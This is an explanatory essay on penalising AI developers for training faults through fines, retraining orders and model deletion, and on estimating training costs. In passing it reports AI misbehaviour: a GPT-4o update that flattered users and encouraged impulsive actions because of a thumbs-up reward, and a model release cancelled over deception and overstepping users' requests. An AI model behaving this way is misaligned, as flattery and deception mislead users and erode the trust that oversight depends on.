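# Setting penalties for AI developers by the cost of training: fines, forced retraining and model deletion

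## Early choices in AI training and the penalties that can follow them

A company that trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model on data it had no right to use, or towards a badly chosen goal, can be fined or ordered to retrain or destroy the model. Fines are the usual remedy. Unlike an ordinary fine, an order to retrain or destroy a model costs the company an amount that depends on how expensive the model is to build, which for the largest models is hundreds of millions of dollars. A regulator could also set a fine as a percentage of the training bill. The question is whether tying penalties to the cost of training makes developers more careful at the start than ordinary fines would, and what drawbacks it has.

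Model deletion as a remedy arose in US consumer protection in 2019, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered the consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy Facebook users' data and the algorithms it had derived from that data. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the remedy from that order to later FTC cases and private lawsuits, including the New York Times's suit against OpenAI.

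### How developers train a model

A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly to reduce the model's errors on a collection of examples.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes model development in stages. Developers first collect data, much of it from the internet, and filter it to remove duplicates and harmful material. Filtering can also reduce the amount of private or copyrighted content. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves.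 The developer may train it further on sample answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Post-training needs less computing power than pre-training but a lot of human labour.

An upstream choice is a decision made before or during training, such as which data to use or what behaviour to reward, that is costly to reverse. Developers often have to make these choices with limited knowledge of their effects, so a bad choice is not always a careless one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the choice of pre-training data greatly affects both what a system can do and how it tends to behave, but that experiments to compare different choices are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

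### A data choice: licensed or scraped

A developer that wants to train a model on a large archive of news articles can pay the publisher for a licence or copy the articles from the publisher's website without permission. Such copying is unlawful in this example, though in practice that depends on the country and the facts. Before training, the developer can stay within the law by paying the licence fee, or by doing without the archive and accepting some loss of quality.

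Once a model has been trained on an archive, the archive's influence is spread across the model's weights. LaLonde, in *Explaining model disgorgement*, compares removing it to getting the butter back out of a baked cake. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023), in *AI Model Disgorgement*, attribute the difficulty to the enormous number of statistical correlations captured in a large model's weights, which make it hard to establish what effect a particular item of data had. The sure remedy is to retrain from scratch on the remaining data, which means paying for pre-training a second time. The new model may also behave differently enough to disrupt the products that depend on it, which can happen even when the same model is retrained on the same data. Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen data without retraining from scratch, but their results on large models are only approximate.

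A developer can prepare for an order to retrain. Achille and colleagues describe designs that split the data into portions, train a small model on each and combine the results, so that the developer can later drop or retrain only the part trained on the offending data. In one set of image-classification tests, designs of this kind cut the time needed to remove an example to as little as 0.3% of the time needed for full retraining, but the resulting models made more errors. The designs save no time if the unlawful data is spread across every portion. Otherwise, an order to retrain would be less of a burden for a developer that had planned for one, whereas such planning would not reduce an ordinary fine.

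### An objective choice: approval or accuracy

The second example concerns what the developer rewards. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In its early account of the cause, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

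*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In the idealised case it analyses, training multiplies the base model's probability of giving each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. The results are then rescaled to add up to one. Some invented figures show how a small bias in the rewards can have a large effect on the model's answers. Suppose a user's question rests on a false belief, and the base model agrees with the user 40% of the time and corrects them 60% of the time. If agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction earns 0, training raises the share of agreeing answers to about 64% at β = 1 and about 83% at β = 2.

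Prevention can take little work. In the same calculation, subtracting 1 from the reward for agreement keeps the share at 40%. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction of this type that stops sycophancy from rising, and a developer can build it into the reward during training.

But a developer has to know that it needs one. OpenAI's pre-launch tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, as one would expect of a model trained to please. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

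Removing this fault was not especially expensive. OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o, and it completed the rollback in about 24 hours, within days of the launch. It had added the new reward in post-training, so the base model needed no repair. A fault in the objective can cost far more when no acceptable version is ready to replace the model. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked. Ray gives no cause for that behaviour, so the case is little evidence about rewards in particular, but it shows that bad behaviour found after training can lead a developer to cancel a whole release.

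### The remedies and what each takes

Wilf-Townsend writes that for decades the standard US response to the unlawful use of data has been some mixture of a fine, deletion of the data and a binding promise to change the company's practices. The table lists the wider range of penalties that a regulator or court might consider for a fault in training.

| Remedy | How it works | What the developer loses |
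|---|---|---|
| Harm-based fine | Set by the harm done, raised to allow for violations that go unpunished | Money, in an amount unrelated to the cost of the model |
| Revenue-based fine | Set as a percentage of the company's sales | Money, and more of it the larger the company |
| Training-cost fine | Set as a percentage of what the training cost | Money, and more of it the dearer the model was to train |
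| Deletion of the data alone | The developer destroys the unlawful data and keeps the model | The use of that data in future training |
| Retraining order | The developer rebuilds or further trains the model to remove a fault | Computing, labour and time, from a little post-training to a complete rebuild |
| Model deletion | The developer destroys the trained model | The model's future profit, or the cost of replacing it |

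Model deletion is also called algorithmic destruction or algorithmic disgorgement. The last term can mislead, because disgorgement is an old legal remedy that takes from a wrongdoer the profit caused by the wrong. As Wilf-Townsend points out, the FTC's wording covers any model that originated even partly in unlawful data, even if that data added little to its value. LaLonde uses "disgorgement" differently, to mean removing the data and its effects while keeping the model. Where no technique can do that, an order to remove the effects amounts to an order to destroy the model.

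### Why deleting the data alone falls short

Deleting the unlawful data might be a complete remedy for a company that merely held it, but a developer wants data in order to train on it. Once training ends, the model's weights hold most of the value the developer paid for, and the model still works after the data is deleted. The developer that copied the news archive could delete every article from its servers and sell the same product the next day. It would lose the chance to train later models on the archive, but Wilf-Townsend notes that even this loss is smaller if the existing model can help to train its successors.

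A fine does not necessarily remove what a company gained from a violation. In 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, dissented, partly because the fine would not undo the value that the data had added to YouTube's predictive algorithm.

The harm can continue after the data is deleted, too. Wilf-Townsend cites researchers at Google who extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data, word for word, from ChatGPT. A model trained on data from one group of people can also infer private facts, such as a health condition, about people who never appeared in the data.

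Even so, a model's value may come only partly from the developer's wrongdoing. If the archive made up a thousandth of the training data and added nothing special, the developer may have gained little more from copying it than the licence fee it avoided.

### Three measures of cost

A penalty based on the cost of training could refer to different costs. In an invented example, a developer spent $100 million on training a model and cannot recover any of it (the sunk training cost, K). Two years later, chips and methods have improved, and the developer could build a lawful model of the same ability for $40 million, including data licences (the replacement cost, R). If it may keep the existing model, it expects to make another $250 million in profit from it (the remaining value, V).

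If a developer spent $100 million training a model, a fine of 20% of the training cost takes $20 million. If the model is deleted instead, the developer will rebuild it, because spending $40 million recovers most of a $250 million business. Its loss is that $40 million plus the profit it misses while it has no model to sell. The original $100 million is not part of the loss, because it is gone whether or not the model survives.

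Now suppose that a competitor has released a better model and V has fallen to $15 million. Rebuilding the model would cost more than it is worth, so the developer does not rebuild it, and deletion costs the developer $15 million. The training-cost fine is still $20 million because K has not changed, so the fine is now the harsher penalty.

LaLonde reasons that because models are large investments, losing one is a serious financial penalty. That holds only while the model would be expensive to replace and still has profit to earn. A large K is evidence of both for a new model, but very weak evidence for an old one. When a developer decides whether to pay for the archive, it has not yet spent K, and the deterrent effect of deletion should depend on what R and V will be when an order arrives, perhaps years later.

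### Whether a large fine would do as well

A fine could in principle deter as strongly as deletion. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a fine could be so large that a company would rather delete its model than pay. But he doubts that existing rules on damages would produce fines that large, and he adds that a company that has paid may keep using the model, along with any harm that involves. With deletion, the regulator also doesn't have to estimate the dollar value of a loss of privacy or the profit from a misused dataset.

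A regulator that never works out the harm or the gain cannot tell whether the penalty is proportionate to either. Wilf-Townsend describes the FTC's approach as a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a model must be deleted if any fraction of its training data, however small, is unlawful. For a very large model, such a rule risks overdeterrence, in which a penalty is so high that it also discourages worthwhile activity. Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, objects that the penalty can also fall on the wrong people. AI products often pass through a chain of companies, so deleting a model at one point can burden businesses that did nothing wrong while costing the one at fault nothing.

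## Working out how large a penalty must be to change the choice

A penalty makes a developer more careful only if the developer, when deciding, expects care to cost less than carelessness. Modern economic work on the size of penalties goes back to Becker (1968), who looked for the punishments that minimise society's total loss from offences, including the harm they do and the cost of catching and punishing offenders. In the basic theory, the right fine depends on the harm and on the chance that the authorities catch the offender, not on how much the offender has invested.

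Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the simplest case. If an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities detect it 25% of the time, the right fine is $1,000 divided by 0.25, or $4,000. The expected fine is then $1,000, the same as the harm, so someone who compares their gain with the expected fine will go ahead only if the gain is larger than the harm.

### From the harm to the fine

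A careless upstream choice resembles an accident more than a deliberate offence, because the developer spends something on care and a fault may still get through. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models accidents this way, and its model applies to training once we add the chance that a fault goes unpunished.

Let x be what the developer spends on care, and p(x) the chance that the model ends up with the fault, which falls as x rises. Let H be the harm that a faulty model does. Society loses the money spent on care plus the expected harm:

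x + p(x)·H

The developer does not bear H. It bears the cost of care plus the risk of a fine F, which it pays only if the fault occurs and a regulator finds it and makes the penalty stick. With q as the enforcement probability, the developer's expected loss is:

x + q·p(x)·F

The two expressions are identical when q·F = H, which gives the main result:

F = H/q

A developer facing this fine will choose the level of care that is best for society. The regulator does not need to know what each precaution costs or how well it works, because the developer will weigh these itself. The training cost K does not appear in either expression because the developer pays it whether or not it takes care.

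A regulator could still express the fine as a percentage θ of K, but the fine is right only when θ = H/(qK). The regulator needs H and q to calculate that percentage, and with those it can set the fine directly at H/q.

The result assumes that the developer can pay, knows q roughly and cares only about its average loss. Polinsky and Shavell expect the best fine to be lower for offenders who dislike risk, since a smaller fine will deter them. Becker adds the cost of enforcement to the fine, so an offender certain to be convicted should pay for both the harm and the cost of catching the offender.

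Some people would find the formula too lenient on deliberate violations. A developer deciding whether to copy a news archive compares the licence fee it would avoid with the expected fine, q·F. If F = H/q, the expected fine equals the harm, so the developer will copy whenever the licence fee is larger than the harm. The formula allows this because the literature conventionally counts the offender's gain as a gain to society. Polinsky and Shavell accept that illicit gains could be left out, in which case more acts would count as undesirable and the best penalties would rise. A legislature that wants no developer to copy the archive, whatever it would save, needs a fine larger than the licence fee divided by q.

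### An audit as an example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can pay $5 million for an audit that traces where its training data came from. The audit cuts the chance that unlawful data ends up in the model from 30% to 5%. Unlawful data would cause $40 million of harm, and the enforcement probability is 20%.

The audit lowers the chance of a $40 million harm by 25 percentage points. This prevents $10 million of expected harm for $5 million, so the audit is worth having. But a fine equal to the harm is too small to give the developer a reason to buy it. With a 20% chance that harm leads to a fine, the audit reduces the expected fine by only 0.2 × 0.25 × $40 million, or $2 million. For the audit to save the developer as much as it costs, the fine must be at least $5 million ÷ (0.2 × 0.25), or $100 million.

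The formula gives a higher figure, $40 million divided by 0.2, or $200 million. Either fine would be large enough to make the developer buy this audit, but the choice between them matters when the developer has other precautions to consider. The audit prevents $10 million in harm, and only a $200 million fine makes that the most the developer would pay for it. With a $100 million fine, the developer would refuse the same audit at $8 million, although it would still be worth having. A $300 million fine would lead the developer to buy it even at $12 million, which is more than the harm it prevents.

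The table applies a fine of 10% of training cost to the same case. The harm, the audit and the enforcement probability stay the same in every row.

| Training cost (K) | Fine at 10% | Expected fines the audit saves | Percentage of K that equals H/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $0.5 million | 200% |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $5 million | 20% |
| $2 billion | $200 million | $10 million | 10% |
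| $10 billion | $1 billion | $50 million | 2% |

A fine of 10% of training cost reaches the $100 million minimum only when training cost at least $1 billion. The developer of a model that cost $100 million to train would ignore the fine. The developer of a model that cost $10 billion would pay up to $50 million for an audit that prevents $10 million of harm, which is overdeterrence.

### Catching more developers or fining them more

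The required fine is very sensitive to q, the probability of enforcement. If the regulator raised q from 0.2 to 0.5, the smallest fine that would persuade the developer to buy the audit would drop from $100 million to $40 million. But raising q requires paying for more investigators, while writing a larger fine into law costs almost nothing. Polinsky and Shavell show that a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection deters as well as a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance, and saves on enforcement. On that reasoning, the cheapest policy is to catch few offenders and fine them as much as they can pay.

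Becker warns that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very high, so raising F can lower q. If doubling the fine from $100 million to $200 million made courts half as likely to impose it, the developer's expected fine would not change. The same could happen with model deletion if courts thought it too harsh for most cases.

*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) also makes the size of the penalty depend on detection. It studies companies that train a model cheaply on the output of a competitor's model, a practice called distillation. The paper assumes that the chance of detection rises with the amount of output taken, and shows that some finite penalty is always enough to stop distillation completely. For some special cases, it uses this relationship to calculate the penalty needed to hold distillation down to a chosen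 level. Stopping distillation completely hurts users, because the original developer no longer faces that competitor and can charge monopoly prices. A penalty large enough to stop it completely can therefore be larger than the best one.

### Whether training cost can stand in for something else

Training cost might still be useful as a proxy for something the regulator cannot observe, such as a model's capacity to harm. Expensive models tend to be more capable and to have more users, so a fault in one could do more damage. But a penalty set as a percentage of K would work on these grounds only if harm rose in proportion to training cost and the probability of enforcement were about the same for every model.

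The harm from unlawful data seems unlikely to scale with training cost, because it depends on whose data it is and what the model reveals or infers from it. A small model trained on stolen medical records could do more harm than a huge one with a few stray news articles in its training set. If a $50 million model and a $1 billion model each did $40 million of harm, the right penalties at q = 0.2 would be 400% and 20% of training cost. The argument is stronger for a badly chosen objective, because the harm from a model that flatters its users grows with the number of users. But a regulator can ask the company how many users it has, and that number tracks the harm more closely than training cost does.

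The second possibility is that K indicates the size of the company, on the view that a rich company will ignore a fine that would deter a small one. The eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted fines to be a share of the offender's fortune. Becker disagrees, arguing that a fine meant to minimise society's losses should depend on the harm and not on the offender's income. In the audit example, a company with $100 billion and a company with $1 billion face the same calculation, so both buy the audit once the fine passes $100 million. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, see the same tension in US law, where courts raise awards against wealthy defendants. They argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily add punitive damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They also doubt that such awards do much to punish corporations, since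 shareholders and customers often bear the cost rather than the employees responsible.

Wealth can matter indirectly. A richer company may have better lawyers and be more likely to escape a penalty, which lowers q and raises the right fine. But K is a poor guide to wealth, because it measures money already spent. A start-up may have spent nearly everything it raised on one training run, while a far richer company trains a small model for a minor product.

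A more promising argument is that care costs more for larger models. Suppose that auditing a dataset costs 0.5% of the training cost K, because larger models need more data and more data takes longer to check. With the other figures as before, the smallest fine that makes the audit pay is 0.5% of K divided by 0.05, or 10% of K, for a model of any size. A fine fixed at that percentage would always be just enough to induce the audit. But it would also induce some audits that cost more than the expected harm they prevent. If the harm stays at $40 million, the audit prevents at most $10 million of expected harm, and it costs more than that once K exceeds $2 billion.

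### When the harm is hard to measure

The remaining argument for basing penalties on training cost is that the regulator can find it in the company's accounts, whereas no one can say exactly what a loss of privacy is worth. When harm is hard to value, the traditional alternative is a penalty based on the offender's gain. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, concede that the gain is sometimes easier to calculate. For example, it may be easier to find out what a factory saved by not installing pollution controls than what its neighbours suffered. They still favour penalties based on harm, because small errors matter much more when the penalty is based on the gain.

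If an act gains someone $1,000 and a court estimates the gain at $950 and confiscates that, the offender keeps $50 and will do it again, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. If the court instead bases the penalty on a harm of $200,000, its estimate can be far off and the penalty will still deter. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the difference with a million imaginary people whose gains and harms each range evenly from $1 to $100, and who know in advance what errors the authority will make. With errors of up to $1 in either measure, society loses 32% of the achievable benefit when penalties are based on gain, and less than 1% when they are based on harm. When the errors in measuring harm are as large as $25, the loss is still only 4% with harm-based penalties, compared with 35% with gain-based ones.

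A gain-based penalty deters even less when harm is uncertain. In another of their examples, an act brings a gain of $100 and a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm. An offender who forfeits the gain only when harm occurs expects to lose $50, which is less than the gain, and goes ahead. If the offender must pay for the harm instead, the expected loss rises to $250, which is enough to deter the act.

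In the audit example, a careless developer gains $5 million by not buying the audit. Taking back $5 million from developers that are caught would have almost no effect, because buying the audit would reduce the expected penalty by only $250,000. The regulator has to divide the gain by the enforcement probability and by the reduction in risk, which again gives a minimum penalty of $100 million. It doesn't need a precise value for the harm to do this, only confidence that the harm is more than $20 million, the level above which the audit is worth buying.

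Polinsky and Shavell allow that a fine equal to the gain plus a safety margin would deter most people even when the court underestimates the gain, and that it could be cheaper to impose than a fine based on harm. They note that in US injury cases other than car accidents, each dollar of liability came with nearly a dollar in legal fees and related expenses.

Training cost measures neither what the victims lost nor what the developer saved, so knowing it accurately does not help much. A rough estimate of harm, or a good estimate of what proper care would have cost, is a better starting point.

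### Penalising only the careless

In the analysis so far, the developer pays whenever the regulator finds the fault, even if the developer was careful. Lawyers call this strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a developer that took proper care pays nothing, even if unlawful data still ended up in the training set.

If proper care means buying the audit, a developer that buys it spends $5 million and faces no fine. One that does not buy it has a 30% chance of a violation and a 20% chance of enforcement, so its expected fine is 6% of F. The audit is cheaper once F exceeds about $83 million. Under strict liability the threshold is $100 million, because a careful developer can still be fined.

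A fine that is too high also does less damage under a negligence rule. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people can escape it by meeting the standard, so they have no reason to do more than the standard requires. A 10% fine on the $10 billion model would be $1 billion, and the developer would still buy just the $5 million audit. A penalty based on training cost is easiest to defend under this rule, because the percentage need not be exact as long as the fine is high enough. The fine could still be too low for a model that was cheap to train.

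The protection depends on the regulator judging care correctly. If it sometimes penalises careful developers, they may spend too much on precautions. The regulator also needs more information than under strict liability, because it has to decide what proper care would have been. It could require developers to check the source and licence of each data collection, but a standard for objectives is harder to write. For example, whether OpenAI was careless to release its GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy depends on what it could have foreseen.

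A negligence rule also leaves some harm uncompensated. After the audit, a 5% risk remains, and other people bear the $2 million of expected harm. Developers may therefore train risky models more often than they would if they had to pay for all the harm.

### Developers that cannot pay

A developer with less than $100 million cannot pay a $100 million fine in full, and raising the fine further has no effect on it. Such a party is judgment-proof. In Shavell's example, an injurer with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

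If the developer in the audit example has assets of $60 million, it can lose no more than that. The audit reduces its expected loss by about $3 million but costs $5 million, so the developer skips the audit even if the law provides for a fine of $1 billion. Only better enforcement would change that choice, and it would have to raise q from 0.2 to about 0.33.

Insolvency and a low chance of detection both lead to too little care, and some earlier writers treated them as one problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating them. The distinction matters because dividing the harm by q makes up for poor detection but makes insolvency more likely. At q = 0.02, the fine for $40 million of harm would be $2 billion. A fine based on training cost has a similar weakness, since a start-up that has just spent its cash on training has a high K but little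 left to pay the fine.

Shavell finds that a negligence rule works better than strict liability when the injurer has limited assets, because proper care removes the liability entirely instead of just making it less likely. In the audit example, the developer needs assets of about $83 million to find the audit worthwhile under negligence, and about $100 million under strict liability. Shavell's model treats care as effort that does not use up the injurer's money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite when care costs money: injurers then take more care under strict liability. The audit does cost money, but allowing for the $5 million it uses up lowers the strict-liability threshold only from $100 million to $99 million, so negligence still works better with these figures.

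Compulsory insurance, which Shavell considers, is one of several other policies that can influence a developer when a fine cannot. The developer pays a premium that reflects the expected harm. This works well if the insurer can see how careful the developer is and set the premium to match. If it cannot, the developer is fully covered and has no reason to take care. An insurer could probably check whether a developer had audited its data, but it would find it harder to judge whether the developer had thought carefully about a reward. Shavell expects an insurer to have similar difficulty telling how well a power company trains the operators of a nuclear plant.

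A regulator could instead demand a minimum level of assets, but Shavell notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that this may exclude small companies whose work is worthwhile. His earlier article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would shut out owners who could easily cover the expected losses. The law can also hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary, which helps when a wealthy group has put a risky project in a company with few assets. Or it can require the precaution directly and make the audit a condition of training.

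### Why economists prefer fines to destruction

A fine moves money from the offender to the public, so society loses only the cost of collecting it. Becker expresses this with a coefficient, b, that converts the offender's loss into society's loss. It is about zero for fines and greater than one for prison, where the prisoner loses time and income and the public also pays for the guards.

Becker's coefficient b also applies to model deletion, which he did not consider. In the earlier example, deletion led the developer to spend $40 million on rebuilding its model, which uses up computing power, electricity and labour. A $40 million fine would cost the developer the same amount, but the public would receive the money. Deletion therefore has a b of about one, or more if customers lose a service they relied on during the rebuild. However, deletion may prevent further harm from the old model.

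Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the authorities should fine an offender as much as it can pay before they use a sanction that consumes resources. Becker likewise accepts that other punishments must supplement fines when the harm exceeds the offender's resources. Deletion could still punish an insolvent developer, but if someone else would buy the model, a court could sell it to pay the fine and preserve its value. Deletion has a clearer advantage where no lawful buyer exists or the model itself is dangerous.

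The preference for fines is much weaker under a negligence rule. If the threat of deletion persuades every developer to take proper care, and the regulator makes no mistakes, the regulator never orders a deletion and society loses nothing from the threat. Polinsky and Shavell make this point about prison. Each mistaken deletion order, however, would destroy something valuable.

In his discussion of antitrust law, Becker argues that if companies had to pay for all the harm their restraints of trade caused, there would be no point in ordering them to stop or breaking them up, because they would stop on their own whenever the harm exceeded their profit. Likewise, a developer that had to pay for all the harm its model caused would delete the model without an order once the harm exceeded its profit. This partly answers Wilf-Townsend's worry that a company can pay a fine and go on using the model,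 since the regulator could keep charging for as long as the harm continued. The approach depends on measuring the harm. Becker admits that serious mistakes would be inevitable, but notes that courts already set damages for injuries that are just as hard to value.

### Making worse violations cost more

Penalties should also rise with the seriousness of the violation, so that a developer that has already broken the law still has a reason not to do something worse. Economists call this marginal deterrence.

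Suppose a developer discovers unlawful data in its training set that would do $2 million of harm and be expensive to remove. It is also considering copying a news archive, which would save a $6 million licence fee but do another $40 million of harm. At q = 0.2, the formula gives a fine of $10 million for the first violation alone and $210 million for both. Copying the archive would add $40 million to the expected fine, so the developer pays for the licence. With a flat fine of 10% of training cost, the developer already faces the full fine for the first violation, so copying the archive saves it $6 million and adds nothing to the penalty.

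Model deletion has the same defect if one unlawful item in the training data is enough to require it. Once a developer knows its data contains one such item, the threat of deletion no longer deters it from adding a million more.

More serious violations may be easier to detect, which would restore some of the difference. In the model of distillation that Sen and colleagues analyse, taking more output raises the chance of detection, so a company that took more would face a larger expected penalty even if the penalty itself were flat. Concealment has the opposite effect, because a developer that expects to lose its model whatever it does has little more to lose by destroying the records of where its data came from, and may escape the penalty if this hides the violation. Developers would have a reason to keep their records and report their own faults if doing so lowered the penalty.

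## Estimating what the training cost and what it would cost to repeat

A regulator that bases a penalty on training cost needs a dollar figure, which developers rarely publish. To estimate the sunk training cost (K), it must decide which costs to count, work out how much computing the training used and convert that to money. To estimate the replacement cost (R), it must also account for how much cheaper it has become to train a model with the same ability.

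### Choosing which costs count

The narrowest measure of training cost is the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, the developer also pays for small experiments, artificial training data, failed attempts and models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research computing with the estimated cost of their final runs. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024. At two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, they accounted for 12.3% and 22.6% over twelve-month periods ending in 2025. At those ratios, a developer whose final run cost $100 million would have spent between $440 million and $1 billion on research computing, including that run.

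The OpenAI figure is partly guesswork. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, took it from press reports of documents shown to investors. Those reports put research computing at $1 billion, with the cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion for 2024. Without that adjustment, the share would be about 12%.

There is also no natural way to assign the cost of experiments to one model, because developers use the results in several. A regulator could divide that cost among a company's released models in proportion to the cost of each final run, but that is only an accounting convention.

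The cost of experiments belongs in K because it is sunk, but most of it does not belong in R. A developer that loses its model still knows which methods worked, so it can go almost straight to a new final run, though it would need some new experiments if the lawful data differed much from the old. Denain and Wu similarly argue that competitors could copy a leading model for a fraction of the original cost if they learned what had worked.

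Models that share a base raise a similar difficulty. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's o-series models, which it presumed were built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, needed 1% to 30% as much computing as their base models. If a developer spends $50 million on a base model and $5 million on turning it into a reasoning model, K for the reasoning model is $5 million or $55 million, depending on whether the base counts. If the fault lies in a reward added during post-training, $5 million is the better figure, because the developer can keep the base. If the fault lies in the pre-training data, the base has to count, and every other model built on it has the same fault. A regulator that penalises several of those models should count the base once, as Denain and Wu do in their totals.

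The cost of a model also includes salaries, data licences and payments to human raters, though most public estimates leave them out. Two honest accountants could reach figures that differ by a factor of ten if the term "training cost" is left undefined. A law that sets fines by training cost can prevent this by specifying which expenses count.

### Counting the operations

Researchers measure training in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Pre-training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. About two of these are used to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the weight. To use invented figures, a model with 400 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 4.8 × 10^25 operations. Many recent models use only some of their weights for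 each token, and the estimate for these models counts only the weights used.

Outsiders usually know neither number for a closed model. They can instead estimate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run, the chips' top speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they reach in practice. A regulator that knows the number of chips and the length of the run can skip estimating operations and calculate the cost by multiplying chip-hours by a price per chip-hour.

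### Converting operations to dollars

Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (top speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For the Nvidia H800 chip, the estimate uses a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, a utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

Some proposed and existing rules for AI developers begin to apply at training runs of 10^26 operations. At 25% utilisation, a run of that size needs about 112 million chip-hours, which cost $225 million at $2 each. The table changes one assumption at a time and rounds to the nearest $5 million, except in the last row.

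| Assumption changed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| None: 25% utilisation, $2 per chip-hour | $225 million |
| 35% utilisation | $160 million |
| 15% utilisation | $375 million |
| $1.50 per chip-hour | $170 million |
| $3.00 per chip-hour | $335 million |
| Lower-precision arithmetic, which the chip performs faster | $145 million |
| One-fifth of operations in reinforcement learning, at 5% utilisation | $405 million |
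| Chips owned and written off over four years | $140 million |
| Chips owned and written off over three years | $185 million |
| All research computing, at the three companies' ratios | $1.0 billion to $2.3 billion |

The run costs between $120 million, with the most favourable utilisation and price, and $560 million, with the least favourable. So even a regulator that knew the exact number of operations would be unsure of the cost by a factor of almost five.

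Reinforcement learning makes the number of operations a worse guide to cost. The model spends much of that stage writing answers, which uses chips inefficiently. In the table, reinforcement learning accounts for one-fifth of the operations but more than half of the cost. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the chips' capacity is used during this stage. Denain and Wu give 5% to 20% in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. At 1%, the run in the table would cost $1.3 billion.

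The two rows for owned chips use invented prices of $40,000 for each chip, including its share of the networking and buildings, and 11 cents an hour for electricity. A developer can reuse chips it owns, so K should include only the value they lost during the run, plus the electricity. K therefore depends on how long the company expects its chips to last, and shortening that from four years to three raises K by about 30%.

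For replacement cost, the rental price is usually the better choice even if the developer owns its chips, because chips used to rebuild the old model cannot serve customers or be rented out at the same time. The lost rent can be substantial. Epoch AI notes, for example, that SpaceX leases some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

### Estimates for recent models

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. It estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, and lasted 90 to 165 days. It put the price at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Middle values give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. If the three inputs vary independently, there is roughly an 80% chance that the true cost is between $200 million and $750 million.

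| Model | Cost of the final run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | $22 million to $112 million | Epoch AI's range of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 operations, at $225 million per 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | About $390 million ($200 million to $750 million) | Epoch AI's figures for chips, days and price |
| GPT-5 (2025) | No dollar estimate, but less computing than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI |
| Hailuo 02 (2025) | $18 million ($5 million to $51 million) | Denain and Wu's estimate for MiniMax's video model |
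| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under about $225 million | Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 operations, at the same rate |

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, but that its whole development probably used more, since OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A fine for GPT-5 would therefore have been lower than one for GPT-4.5 if it were based on the final run, but probably higher if it were based on all research computing.

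Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing used to train them have typically been too high. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the disclosure as saying that many models used "considerably less", and reports that Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes post-training. One reply to that post points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more, because the disclosure only covers "most" models.

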